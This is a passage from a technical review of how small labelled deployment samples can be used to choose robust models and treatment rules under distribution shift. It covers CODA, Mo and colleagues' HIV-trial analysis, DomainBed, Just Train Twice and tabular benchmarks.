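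*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate method called CODA. It first combines all the models' predictions into a provisional label for each case. It uses these labels to make initial estimates of how often each model confuses one class with another and the probability that each model is the best. It then selects the one case whose label is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that case, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

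Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks. On more than half of them, it found a model within 1 point of the best using fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. It did better than five other methods, including random sampling, on 18 of the tasks.

Four of the tasks are particularly relevant because they come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural distribution shifts. The candidates, saved at different stages of training, included models trained with ERM and with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Kay and colleagues used only tasks where choosing with the standard validation data lost more than 1 point of accuracy. The table shows the average selection regret over the first 100 labels, calculated from the cumulative totals.

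| Task | Random sampling (points) | CODA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Toxic online comments | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Random sampling did fairly well. Its average regret was below 3 points on every task, even though the averages include choices made after only a few labels. CODA was better on the two tasks with many classes and worse on the two binary tasks. Kay and colleagues attribute its failure on the toxic comments to unbalanced classes combined with biased models. The best model there was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one, and CODA at first overestimated how common the rare class was.

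CODA may also start by ranking the wrong model first if most candidates in a grid of robustness levels rely on a pattern that no longer holds in deployment. Those candidates will then make the same mistakes, and the provisional labels will rank them above the few robust models that are right. New labels can correct this, and including similar numbers of candidates from each part of the grid would reduce the risk.

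If an algorithm chose which cases to label because they were informative, the labeled cases are not a random sample, and the guarantees and certificates above do not directly apply. Weighting each case according to its probability of selection can remove the bias, but Kay and colleagues note that the resulting estimates are very noisy when there are few labels.

An analyst who wants a certificate can instead label random cases one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values are not valid for this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a low one by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a method that works like a series of bets. To test whether a candidate's error rate is below 20%, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each correct answer and by 0.2 after each error. If the true error rate is 20% or more, the stake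 does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, the analyst can certify a candidate as soon as its stake reaches 100. This takes at least 26 labels, compared with 21 for a test with a fixed sample size, but the analyst doesn't have to choose the number in advance.

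## Results for treatment rules: simulations and an HIV trial

Most of the evidence on tuning treatment rules comes from the paper that proposed the procedure. In the curved-boundary example, a fixed c of 20 helped in some deployment populations and did harm in others. Choosing c on 50 cases removed nearly all of the harm. Mo and colleagues also tried fixed values of 2.71, 6.51 and 10.31. The range of results widened as c rose, and the largest gain generally grew much faster than the largest loss, so a low fixed c limits the harm but gives up much of the benefit.

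### Ten inputs and 50 calibration cases

Mo and colleagues' main simulation has ten inputs, but only the first two affect which treatment is better. The benefit of A over B is still x₂ − (x₁³ − 2x₁), and every outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In each of 500 repetitions, they trained one ordinary and 100 robust linear rules on 1,000 source cases. They then shifted the mean of the first two inputs and drew 50 calibration cases from the new population.

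They chose c either with inverse-probability weighting on a small randomised trial or with the plug-in score, which needs only the inputs of the 50 people. The table gives each rule's relative regret for six of the 16 deployment means in the published results.

| Deployment mean of the first two inputs | Ordinary rule | Tuned on trial data | Tuned on inputs alone | Penalised regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
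| (0, 0), no shift | 5% | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| (0.734, 0.734) | 28% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| (0, 1.958) | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| (1.958, 0) | 9% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| (1.469, 1.469) | 55% | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| (1.958, 1.958) | 83% | 10% | 9% | 32% |

The direction of the shift mattered at least as much as its size. Moving either input alone by 1.958 standard deviations left the ordinary rule within about 10% of the best linear rule. Moving both by 1.469, a shift of similar length (2.08), raised the ordinary rule's relative regret to 55%. This combined shift moves many people into the region where the ordinary rule is wrong, as in the example with two inputs.

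Mo and colleagues also tried every combination of means between −2.448 and 2.448. The ordinary rule's relative regret reached 108%, which is worse than assigning treatments by coin toss. The rule tuned on trial data had a relative regret of at most 24%.

The largest shift in the table is 2.77 standard deviations. When k = 2, c would have to be about 46 for the uncertainty set to contain this shift, but the grid stopped at 20. The tuned rules still achieved more than 90% of the best linear rule's value. In this simulation, then, rules did well with uncertainty sets much too small to contain the deployment distribution, although Li, Li and Luedtke suspected that in unfavourable problems a rule might do well only once its set was large enough to contain it.

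The last column of the table shows penalised regression, as a check on how much of the gain requires robust training. This method fits a linear model of the outcome, drops weak variables and recommends the treatment with the better predicted outcome. It uses no uncertainty set or calibration data, but it beat both tuned rules at six of the 16 means.

A short calculation explains why. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares approximates the treatment benefit by x₂ − x₁, because the average of x₁ × x₁³ under a standard normal distribution is 3, which makes the coefficient on x₁ equal to 2 − 3 = −1. The resulting boundary has a slope of 1, compared with a little under one half for the source-optimal line. Least squares penalises large errors heavily, so people far from the centre, where the cubic term is large, make the line steeper. The steeper line happens to suit these shifts. It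 has a somewhat lower value at the source and is not steep enough for the largest shifts, where the tuned rules did much better. An analyst should therefore include a few differently trained rules among the candidates, since they too can be scored on the calibration set.

### The cost when nothing has shifted

When the deployment population matched the source, the ordinary rule had an average centred value of 0.944. Tuning on trial data reduced this to 0.837, a loss of 11%, and tuning on inputs alone reduced it to 0.921, a loss of 2%. The loss was larger with trial data because the score used for tuning then includes the noise in 50 outcomes.

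Results varied around these averages from one calibration set to another. Multiplying the published standard errors by the square root of 500 gives the standard deviation across repetitions. Without a shift, the standard deviation of the final rule's value was 0.18 after tuning on trial data, 0.06 after tuning on inputs and 0.03 for the ordinary rule. An analyst has only one calibration set, and with an unlucky one the loss could be considerably more than 11%. At the largest shift in the table, the ordinary rule's value varied more than that of the rule tuned on trial data, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 1.0. The ordinary rule, which also did poorly on average at that shift, was unreliable because small changes in its slope affected many people.

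Whether tuning is worthwhile thus depends on how likely a shift is. Suppose the deployment population either matches the source or has moved to (1.958, 1.958), and the analyst wants the lowest expected relative regret. Tuning on trial data raises relative regret by 10.7 points in the first case and lowers it by 73.4 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the shift exceeds about 13%. If the possible shift is only to (0.734, 0.734), tuning lowers relative regret by 4.6 points when the shift occurs and is worthwhile only if the shift's probability is above 70%. For tuning on inputs alone, the thresholds are 3% and 30%.

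Tuning on inputs gave the higher average value at 15 of the 16 means, although the two methods were often very close after a large shift. This setting is the most favorable one for tuning on inputs, because the treatment effects do not change. Mo and colleagues found that increasing the calibration set from 50 to 100 improved the tuned rules further.

### When treatment effects change too

In the simulation with two partly hidden subgroups, both the mix of people and the treatment effects change. Subgroup 1, which benefits less from treatment A, makes up 75% of the source population. Mo and colleagues varied its share in deployment and followed the same steps as before, except that the grid for c ended at 10. The table shows the average centred values.

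| Share of subgroup 1 in deployment | Ordinary rule | Tuned on trial data | Tuned on inputs alone | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.143 | 1.267 | 1.160 | 1.665 |
| 0.25 | 1.232 | 1.305 | 1.247 | 1.537 |
| 0.50 | 1.383 | 1.395 | 1.388 | 1.444 |
| 0.75 (as at the source) | 1.535 | 1.520 | 1.534 | 1.545 |
| 0.90 | 1.632 | 1.614 | 1.628 | 1.679 |

Tuning on inputs was better when the share stayed at 0.75 or rose to 0.9. Once the share fell to 0.5 or below, tuning on trial data was better, and its advantage grew as the share fell further.

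The order reverses because the plug-in score carries over treatment effects from the source. When the share falls from 0.75 to 0.1, the means of the first two inputs each move by 0.65 standard deviations, in opposite directions. The plug-in score reflects this modest covariate shift but not the larger change in treatment effects.

The score from a deployment trial reflects the new effects but is noisier than the plug-in score. The value of the chosen rule varied more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 compared with 0.09 for tuning on inputs. At a share of 0.1, that noise did less harm than the bias in the plug-in score. At 0.75, there was no bias from changed effects, and the noise was the main difference between the two scores.

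Neither method came close to the best linear rule after a large change. At a share of 0.1, tuning on trial data closed 24% of the gap between the ordinary rule and the best linear rule, while tuning on inputs closed 3%. Mo and colleagues trained all the candidates on the source effects, and choosing among them cannot correct those effects. Training on some of the deployment outcomes might close more of the gap, but 50 outcomes is a small number to train on.

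### Women in an HIV trial

The only test on real patients uses ACTG 175, a trial that randomly assigned 2,139 people with HIV to four treatments. Mo and colleagues compared two of them, didanosine and a combination of zidovudine and zalcitabine. Of the 1,085 people who received either one, only 180 were women. Eligibility criteria may also make HIV trials less representative of women. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that the criteria of many trials by the same research group would have excluded 28% to 68% of HIV-positive women in a representative American cohort.

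The outcome was the change in CD4 count after about 20 weeks. This count is the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, per cubic millimetre of blood. On average, the combination did worse than didanosine by 8.97 cells among men and by 1.39 among women. A rule fitted mostly to men might therefore suit women badly.

In each of 1,500 repetitions, Mo and colleagues drew 651 patients for training, including 108 women. They used 50 of the other 72 women for calibration and the remaining 22 for testing. They estimated treatment effects from 12 patient characteristics by fitting a random forest to each treatment group and taking the difference between the two forests' predictions. They also tested residual weighted learning, another way to train a rule without robustness.

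| Rule | Average CD4 gain in test women | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 10.59 | 0.86 |
| Residual weighted learning | 10.76 | 0.86 |
| Tuned on inputs alone | 11.16 | 0.85 |
| Tuned on trial data | 11.81 | 0.84 |
| Best c, chosen on test results | 13.94 | 0.84 |

Tuning on trial data added 1.22 cells to the ordinary rule's result, or 36% of the 3.35 cells that the best c added. Tuning on inputs added 0.56 cells, or 17%. Both results are weak, because choosing between the ordinary rule and the rule with the best c by coin toss would gain half of the 3.35 cells on average.

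Mo and colleagues offer two explanations: extreme outcomes add noise to a score based on 50 women, and the random forests may have estimated treatment effects poorly for women. The noise mainly affects tuning on trial data. Poor estimates directly affect tuning on inputs and can also make the candidates worse.

The noise was severe. The published standard error of 0.86 over 1,500 repetitions implies that the result on a single test set of 22 women had a standard deviation of about 33 cells. Suppose two rules recommend different treatments for 20% of women, each treatment is assigned with probability one half, and outcomes are equally variable among those women. The difference between the rules on 50 women would then have a standard error of about 14 cells. With a true difference of 3.35 cells, the better rule would score higher only 59% of the time.

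The way the study divided the women probably contributed too. A woman in the calibration set cannot also be in that repetition's test set. If the 50 calibration women happen to include those whose outcomes most favour a high c, the procedure is more likely to choose a high c, and the remaining women will favour it less than the full group of 180 does. This makes tuning look worse compared with the best c for the group. In practice, an analyst would apply the rule to new patients, and using some patients for calibration would not leave fewer like them among the new ones.

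### How much the HIV results can show

The 1,500 repetitions all use the same 180 women, and each woman appears in the test set about 183 times. The standard errors therefore measure how precisely the study averaged over random splits of these patients. Running four times as many repetitions would halve them, even with no new patients.

If the standard errors came from independent comparisons, the gain from tuning on trial data would be about one standard error of the difference, and the gain from the best c about 2.8. Both rules in each comparison are tested on the same women, so the average difference across splits should be more precise than this. But for conclusions about other women, the relevant sample size is 180. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of a difference between two rules on 180 women is about 7 cells, which is six times the gain from tuning on trial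 data and twice the gain from the best c.

A few patients can therefore decide the ranking. Mo and colleagues note that only six of the women had a record of homosexual activity, one of the 12 characteristics in the rule. The four who received the combination had CD4 changes of 123, 34, −11 and 158, and the two who received didanosine had changes of −41 and −182. If a rule gave all six the combination instead of didanosine in every repetition, its average estimated gain would rise by

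2 × (123 + 34 − 11 + 158 + 41 + 182)/180 = 5.9 cells,

where the factor of 2 comes from the treatment probability of one half. This is more than the entire advantage of the best c.

Mo and colleagues suggest that these six women help explain why higher values of c did well, but their outcomes alone are unlikely to explain it. A higher total favours the combination, and the coefficient on homosexual activity rose from −0.40 at c = 1 to 0.03 at c = 16.2. But the rule's intercept fell from −0.02 to −0.61 over the same range. For a woman with this history, average values of the continuous characteristics, and zeros for the other yes-or-no ones, the total moved from −0.42 to −0.58, slightly further towards didanosine. The higher coefficient mostly offset the fall in the intercept for these women, while other women moved much further towards didanosine.

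It is also doubtful that the best c is 16.2, because Mo and colleagues chose it using the same test results that they used to report its value. This selection adds little error from the random splits, since neighbouring rules at the top of the grid were nearly identical and there were 1,500 repetitions. The larger problem is that all the repetitions use the same women. Even if the ordinary rule and the robust rule at 16.2 were equally good for women in general, the robust rule would lead by at least 3.35 cells in about a third of samples of 180 women if the two rules disagreed on 20% of them, and in about a quarter if they disagreed on 10%.

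Women made up 108 of the 651 training patients, so moving to an all-female population multiplies each woman's weight by about six and reduces each man's to zero. With k = 2, the uncertainty set contains this shift when c is at least √(651/108), or about 2.5. A rule with a much higher c can still perform better, but the reason may be chance or errors in the estimated treatment effects rather than the change in the proportion of women.

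The 13.94 is therefore probably too high an estimate of what the best c could achieve for new women. The true possible gain could be much smaller than 3.35 cells, in which case the 36% figure understates how well tuning did. The trial is too noisy to show whether tuning helped or failed. Confirming a gain of 3.35 cells with the simple weighting score would take about 7,000 women under the same assumptions.

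### Later work on robust policies

Several later papers develop robust training for treatment rules and similar policies without testing this way of choosing c. In October 2026, Mandal published new guarantees for rules trained on observational data, but took the size of the uncertainty set as given. The paper lists choosing this size from a small target sample as future work that "would be valuable for practice".

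Mandal's experiment would be a demanding test of that step. It simulates a job-training programme using the characteristics of six Californian counties, because the original records are not public. The treatment effect varies with age and education, and its relation to education has one sign in the three training counties and the opposite sign in the three test counties. A plug-in score would carry over the wrong relation, as it did in the simulation with two subgroups, but a small trial in a test county could reveal the change.

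One robust method, which minimises the average of the worst losses, did significantly better than the ordinary rule in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. It also did better in the training counties, so its advantage may not come entirely from protection against the shift.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also from October 2026, uses calibration data from the target population to set the radius of an uncertainty set for general decision problems. It chooses a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability. The required radius shrinks towards zero as the calibration sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow. The best c in Mo and colleagues' procedure need not shrink with more calibration data, because their uncertainty set stays centred on the source.

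Two papers from 2025 use deployment data to learn the treatment rule itself. *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, which studies sepsis patients in two intensive-care databases, reweights source patients so that their inputs match the target population's. In its simulations, the rule learned with these weights was much closer to the best rule for the target population than the rule learned without them. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* also uses treatments and outcomes from the target population, and allows the best rule to differ between populations.

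An analyst may also need one rule for several populations. Li, Li and Luedtke suggest using a calibration sample from each population to estimate every candidate's value there, then choosing the c whose lowest value across the populations is highest. In a programme like the one Mandal simulates, this would mean a small trial in each new county. A reliable choice would take more data than a choice for one county, as with any score for the worst-performing group.

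## Results for image, text and tabular classifiers

Researchers who test classifiers under distribution shift also have to choose among trained models, and some use labelled data from outside the source distribution to do so. Much of the evidence comes from *domain generalization*, in which a model trains on data from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and then classifies data from a new domain. Researchers tune the learning rate and other ordinary training settings, and often a robustness parameter as well.

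### Three protocols and how they differ from a random deployment sample

| Protocol | Labelled data used for the choice | Difference from a small random sample of deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Test-domain validation | Part of the deployment domain | Usually much larger |
| Out-of-distribution validation | A domain that is neither source nor deployment | Its shift may have a different size or direction |
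| Group-labelled validation | Validation data with each example's group recorded | The score is accuracy on the worst group, not average accuracy in deployment |

Test-domain validation is the closest method to the procedure Mo and colleagues proposed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, included it in DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, chose settings on 20% of it and measured final accuracy on the other 80%. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, that 20% is between 334 and 786 labelled images, compared with the 50 cases Mo and colleagues used. The PACS range is calculated from image counts in Zaveri (2026), *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*.

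Out-of-distribution validation uses labeled data from an extra domain, so it needs no labels from the deployment domain. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) used it for two of its seven datasets, following earlier work on the same data. It works well if the extra domain differs from the source in roughly the same way as the deployment domain.

Group labels record features such as the background of a photograph. An analyst who scores models by accuracy on their worst group prepares for any mix of the groups, including mixes that will never occur. If only the proportions of the groups change, and the analyst knows the deployment proportions, weighting each group's accuracy by its deployment proportion is better, as with a stratified sample.

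### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label well in some domains, but the relation reverses in another, so a model that relies on colour fails there. Researchers used the dataset to demonstrate *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a method for training models to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain.

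Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2020 that much of IRM's apparent advantage depended on how researchers chose its settings. They trained 20 randomly chosen configurations of each method, then picked one using either held-out source data or validation data from the test domain. The table shows accuracy in the test domains. The last two columns are averages over the other six datasets, calculated from the published results. Here, Group DRO treats each source domain as a group.

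| Method | Colored MNIST, chosen on source data | Colored MNIST, chosen on deployment data | Other datasets, chosen on source data | Other datasets, chosen on deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 67.8% | 69.6% |

IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST when settings were selected with deployment data, but the advantage disappeared when they were selected with source data alone. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes this to the misleading colour pattern also being present in the source validation set, where models that exploit it score well. Source-only selection therefore rejects the settings that would have made IRM ignore colour.

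On the other six datasets, ERM had the highest average of the three methods either way. In the version of the study published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods and found that none beat ERM by more than one point on average under the same conditions.

Deployment data cannot help much if none of the candidates is much better than ERM. Ye and colleagues used test-domain validation on a version of Colored MNIST with a fixed split, where IRM reached 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. With the same validation method on a modified version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ERM reached 87.2%, group DRO 87.5% and IRM 85.4%.

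### The dispute over leakage

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark methods, because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen. They recommend that researchers disclose it and limit how often they use the test domain for each method, since one could otherwise train on that domain. In their own tests, they scored each configuration once, at the end of training. Scoring a model repeatedly during training and keeping the best version would have added many more candidates.

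Two later papers take a similar view. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that methods with more settings and training tricks gain more from this kind of tuning, because they have more freedom to fit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) extends the objection to group labels, because choosing a method's settings by worst-group accuracy uses group information even if the method supposedly needs none.

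The argument for using deployment data is that source data can be misleading. Ye and colleagues chose test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA because, when the source contains a misleading correlation, very high accuracy in the training domains often goes with low accuracy in new ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* uses source validation for a fair comparison, but expresses doubt that it is the best guide. Deployment data may also be easy to get. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

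The disagreement is mostly about which question an experiment should answer. Deployment labels are a leak in an experiment that tests how well a method works with source data alone, but there is no reason to avoid them when the question is what to do with 50 labelled deployment cases. Experiments of the second kind are fair as long as researchers report the number of labels and give every method, including ERM, the same labels and the same number of candidates.

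In the DomainBed results, IRM would appear to beat ERM by 18.2 points on Colored MNIST if IRM were chosen on deployment data and ERM on source data. But ERM gains 6.5 points when it is also chosen on deployment data, so only 11.7 points come from the method. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM's lead would be 2.2 points in the unequal comparison, but it is only 0.3 points when both methods are chosen on deployment data.

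### Choosing on a third domain: hospital data

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested out-of-distribution validation on medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. One task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They trained the models on patients from three regions of the United States and tested them on patients from a fourth, the South. For validation, they used 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region.

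To create larger shifts, Zhang and colleagues added a feature that equaled the true outcome except in some patients, for whom it was wrong. In the most extreme version, it was wrong for 10% of source patients on average, 50% of validation patients and 90% of test patients. A model that relied on this feature would do well on source patients and very badly on test patients.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last row covers a separate task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital with models trained on American data.

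| Data | ERM, chosen on source | ERM, chosen on third domain | Group DRO, chosen on source | Group DRO, chosen on third domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added feature wrong for 10% at the source | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.317 | 0.677 |
| Added feature wrong for 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.724 |
| Added feature wrong for 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| Intensive care, no added feature | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.860 |
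| Chest X-rays, unaltered | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.725 | 0.730 |

In the first row, the choice of validation data mattered far more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. ERM has no robustness parameter, so its gain came from ordinary differences between training runs, such as the learning rate. This is a reason to include several ERM models among the candidates. Even the better choice scored only 0.678, far below the 0.871 that ERM reached without the misleading feature.

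The third domain, intensive care, showed little or no benefit on unaltered data, where there was hardly any shift to correct. ERM models trained in other regions did as well in the South as models trained there. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger penalties for differences between domains could significantly reduce accuracy here.

The large gain in the first row also depended on a helpful validation domain, whose shift Zhang and colleagues deliberately set between those of the source and test domains. In practice, an analyst would not know whether a third hospital's shift fell between the two, but a random sample from the deployment hospital would reflect the actual shift there.

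### Tuning with group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the robustness parameter c from the treatment-rule work. One of its methods, CVaR DRO, is the version with infinite k, which limits every density ratio to c.

Liu and colleagues used two image datasets and two text datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training data appear over water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

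| Dataset | Chosen c | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, CVaR DRO | Average, ERM | Average, CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| CelebA | 117 | 47.2% | 64.4% | 95.6% | 82.5% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 67.9% | 68.0% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| CivilComments | – | 57.4% | 60.5% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The chosen c ranged from 2 to 117, so no single default would have suited all these datasets. The gain was large only on CelebA, where it came with a 13-point drop in average accuracy.

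Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the deployment population. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the CelebA training data. If they are the worst group for both models and the other groups keep their relative sizes, CVaR DRO would have higher overall accuracy than ERM only if blond men made up more than about 44% of deployment cases. Average accuracy on a random deployment sample would therefore favour ERM in most realistic populations. The worst-group score is the right one if the analyst cares about that group for its own sake.

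The benefit of CVaR DRO depended on tuning it for the worst group. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, both lower than for ERM tuned for the worst group. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, so the robustness parameter was only part of the difference.

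The paper's own method, Just Train Twice (JTT), was even more sensitive to tuning. It trains an ordinary model for a short time, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. This weight is a kind of robustness parameter, since setting it to 1 gives ERM. JTT trains without group labels, but it needed them to choose good settings. When tuned with group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.5% and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

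### Shrinking the tuning set

Liu and colleagues then tuned JTT again on smaller parts of the validation sets. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with the approximate number of validation examples in brackets.

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% (1,200) | 81.1% (20,000) |
| One fifth | 84.0% (240) | 81.1% (4,000) |
| One tenth | 86.9% (120) | 81.1% (2,000) |
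| One twentieth | 76.0% (60) | 82.2% (1,000) |

(The caption places the fall at one twentieth on CelebA, but the figures in the table and the accompanying text place it on Waterbirds.)

Making a good choice on Waterbirds took more than 60 images, and 120 were enough. The result with 60 was still above the 72.6% that ERM reached after tuning on the full set. With four groups, a sample of 60 has at most 15 images from the smallest group. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 85%, its measured accuracy on 15 images has a standard error of about 9 points, so a drop of this size is not surprising.

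The CelebA result is more surprising, because the chosen model did as well as before even though a sample of 1,000 would contain only about nine blond men. Accuracy was the same at the three larger sizes, which suggests that the same settings were chosen each time. This could happen if they were clearly better than the alternatives. The table gives only one result for each size and doesn't show how much it would vary with another sample, so the exact sample size at which performance falls is uncertain.

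Xue and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation on a small set of labelled deployment images to choose the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and, for their own method, the relative weight of source and deployment data. The set had as few as four images, but somewhat more in most cases. Across five image datasets, accuracy was mostly within 10% of what they got by tuning on a large deployment validation set.

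This shows that very small samples can give usable settings, but it is weak evidence for choosing a robustness parameter. The images were also used for training, so they did more than help select a setting. A loss of up to 10% is also large compared with the differences between methods. Using the large validation set, Xue and colleagues' method beat the alternatives by an average of 4.3% with two images per class. Four images can produce only five accuracy scores, from zero to four correct, so many settings must get the same score.

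### Better use of source data: the 2026 evidence

Deployment labels would be less useful if an analyst could choose well with source data alone. One way to try this is to imitate the shift by training on some source domains and scoring on another. In DomainBed, this leave-one-domain-out method did worse on average than ordinary source validation. For ERM, average accuracy over the seven datasets was 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 67.0% with source validation.

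Zaveri's November 2026 study tested whether a more careful version of the rule would do better. For each image task, Zaveri trained the same network with 64 configurations. The rule first kept the 16 with the best balanced accuracy on pooled validation data from all the source domains. Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight. From these 16, the rule picked the configuration with the highest average score on left-out source domains minus the standard deviation between domains, which penalises uneven performance.

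Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others with 14 target domains in all. With the two test datasets weighted equally, the rule beat pooled source validation by an average of 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better in five domains and worse in nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one set of car-interior images.

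In an earlier stage of the study, Zaveri trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of three kinds of product and tested them on a fourth. A score that combined the average and worst accuracy on left-out products led to slightly worse choices than pooled validation, with a difference of −0.34 points (interval −0.65 to −0.05).

These results give no reason to prefer the more complicated source-based scores, although the intervals are consistent with modest gains on images. They do not directly show how much deployment labels would help, because none of the selection rules used them. The 64 configurations differed in settings such as learning rate and dropout, so the results don't cover robust training either.

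The development stage gives an indirect estimate of how much choosing with deployment data could help. Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations on eight tasks. The configuration with the best pooled source score was on average 0.94 points less accurate on the target than the best configuration. A perfect choice with deployment data could therefore have gained only about 0.94 points, and probably less, because the highest of 64 noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

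It would be hard to capture such a gain with a small calibration set. If one of two models is truly 0.94 points better and they disagree on 15% of cases, the better model would come out ahead only about 57% of the time with 60 labelled cases. Choosing among all 64 configurations this way could easily do worse than choosing by source score.

But the eight tasks came from VLCS and Office-Home, two image datasets on which deployment data had also made little difference in DomainBed. Using deployment data to choose the model in DomainBed changed ERM's accuracy by +0.4 points on VLCS and −0.4 on Office-Home, but added 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, a dataset of photographs from wildlife cameras in different places. Zaveri used Terra Incognita only in the confirmation stage, without measuring every configuration, so the 0.94 points may understate how much deployment labels help on harder shifts.

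Zaveri's results also show a risk in retraining after choosing a configuration. Across random seeds, the same configuration's accuracy in a target domain typically varied by 2.3 points (one standard deviation) on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on the car images. A model's score on the calibration set depends partly on its seed, so it is safer to deploy the scored model than to train a new one, whose accuracy the score predicts less well.

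### Tabular data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment. The methods included CVaR DRO and a DRO method whose uncertainty set corresponds to k = 2. None consistently beat standard tree-based models. The robust methods tended to narrow the gap between source and deployment accuracy by lowering source accuracy rather than raising deployment accuracy.

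However, Gardner and colleagues chose every model by source validation accuracy, after 100 trials per method. As on Colored MNIST, this could have eliminated the robust settings that would have helped. The correlation of 0.81 they found between source and deployment accuracy, across all tasks and methods, does not show that source accuracy ranks the candidates for a single task correctly. Some tasks are easier than others both before and after a shift, and this alone would produce a correlation.

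A robust method can also do well without deployment labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts TabPFN, a large model that makes predictions for a new table by comparing each row with labelled examples. The method groups the training rows by similarity within each class, then uses group DRO to adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters. It uses no true group labels for training or selection. Average worst-group accuracy on five datasets rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Adjusting the same parameters with ERM gave 47.3%, so the robust objective accounts for the gain.

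The benefit was not universal. When Kim and colleagues predicted income from census data, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts, where accuracy averaged over the groups also fell, by 3 points. Labelled cases from each state could reveal such a difference, but it would take many of them. If the original and robust models disagreed on 10% of people, confirming a 3-point difference in ordinary accuracy would take about 860 labelled cases.

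## Other uses of the samples, and what to do without them

Besides choosing a robustness parameter, an analyst with a sample from the deployment distribution could build the uncertainty set around the sample, use it to reweight the source data, or retrain part of the model on it.

### Centring the uncertainty set on the deployment sample

In Mo and colleagues' procedure, every candidate guards against shifts away from the source distribution in all directions. Li, Li and Luedtke question this because the analyst has data that show where the deployment distribution is.

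Their example has a single input, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

| Input | Source probability | Deployment probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 9/10 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/20 | 0.15 |

With k = 2, a set centred on the source contains the deployment distribution only if c is at least

√((0.15² + 2.7² + 0.15²)/3) = √2.445 ≈ 1.56.

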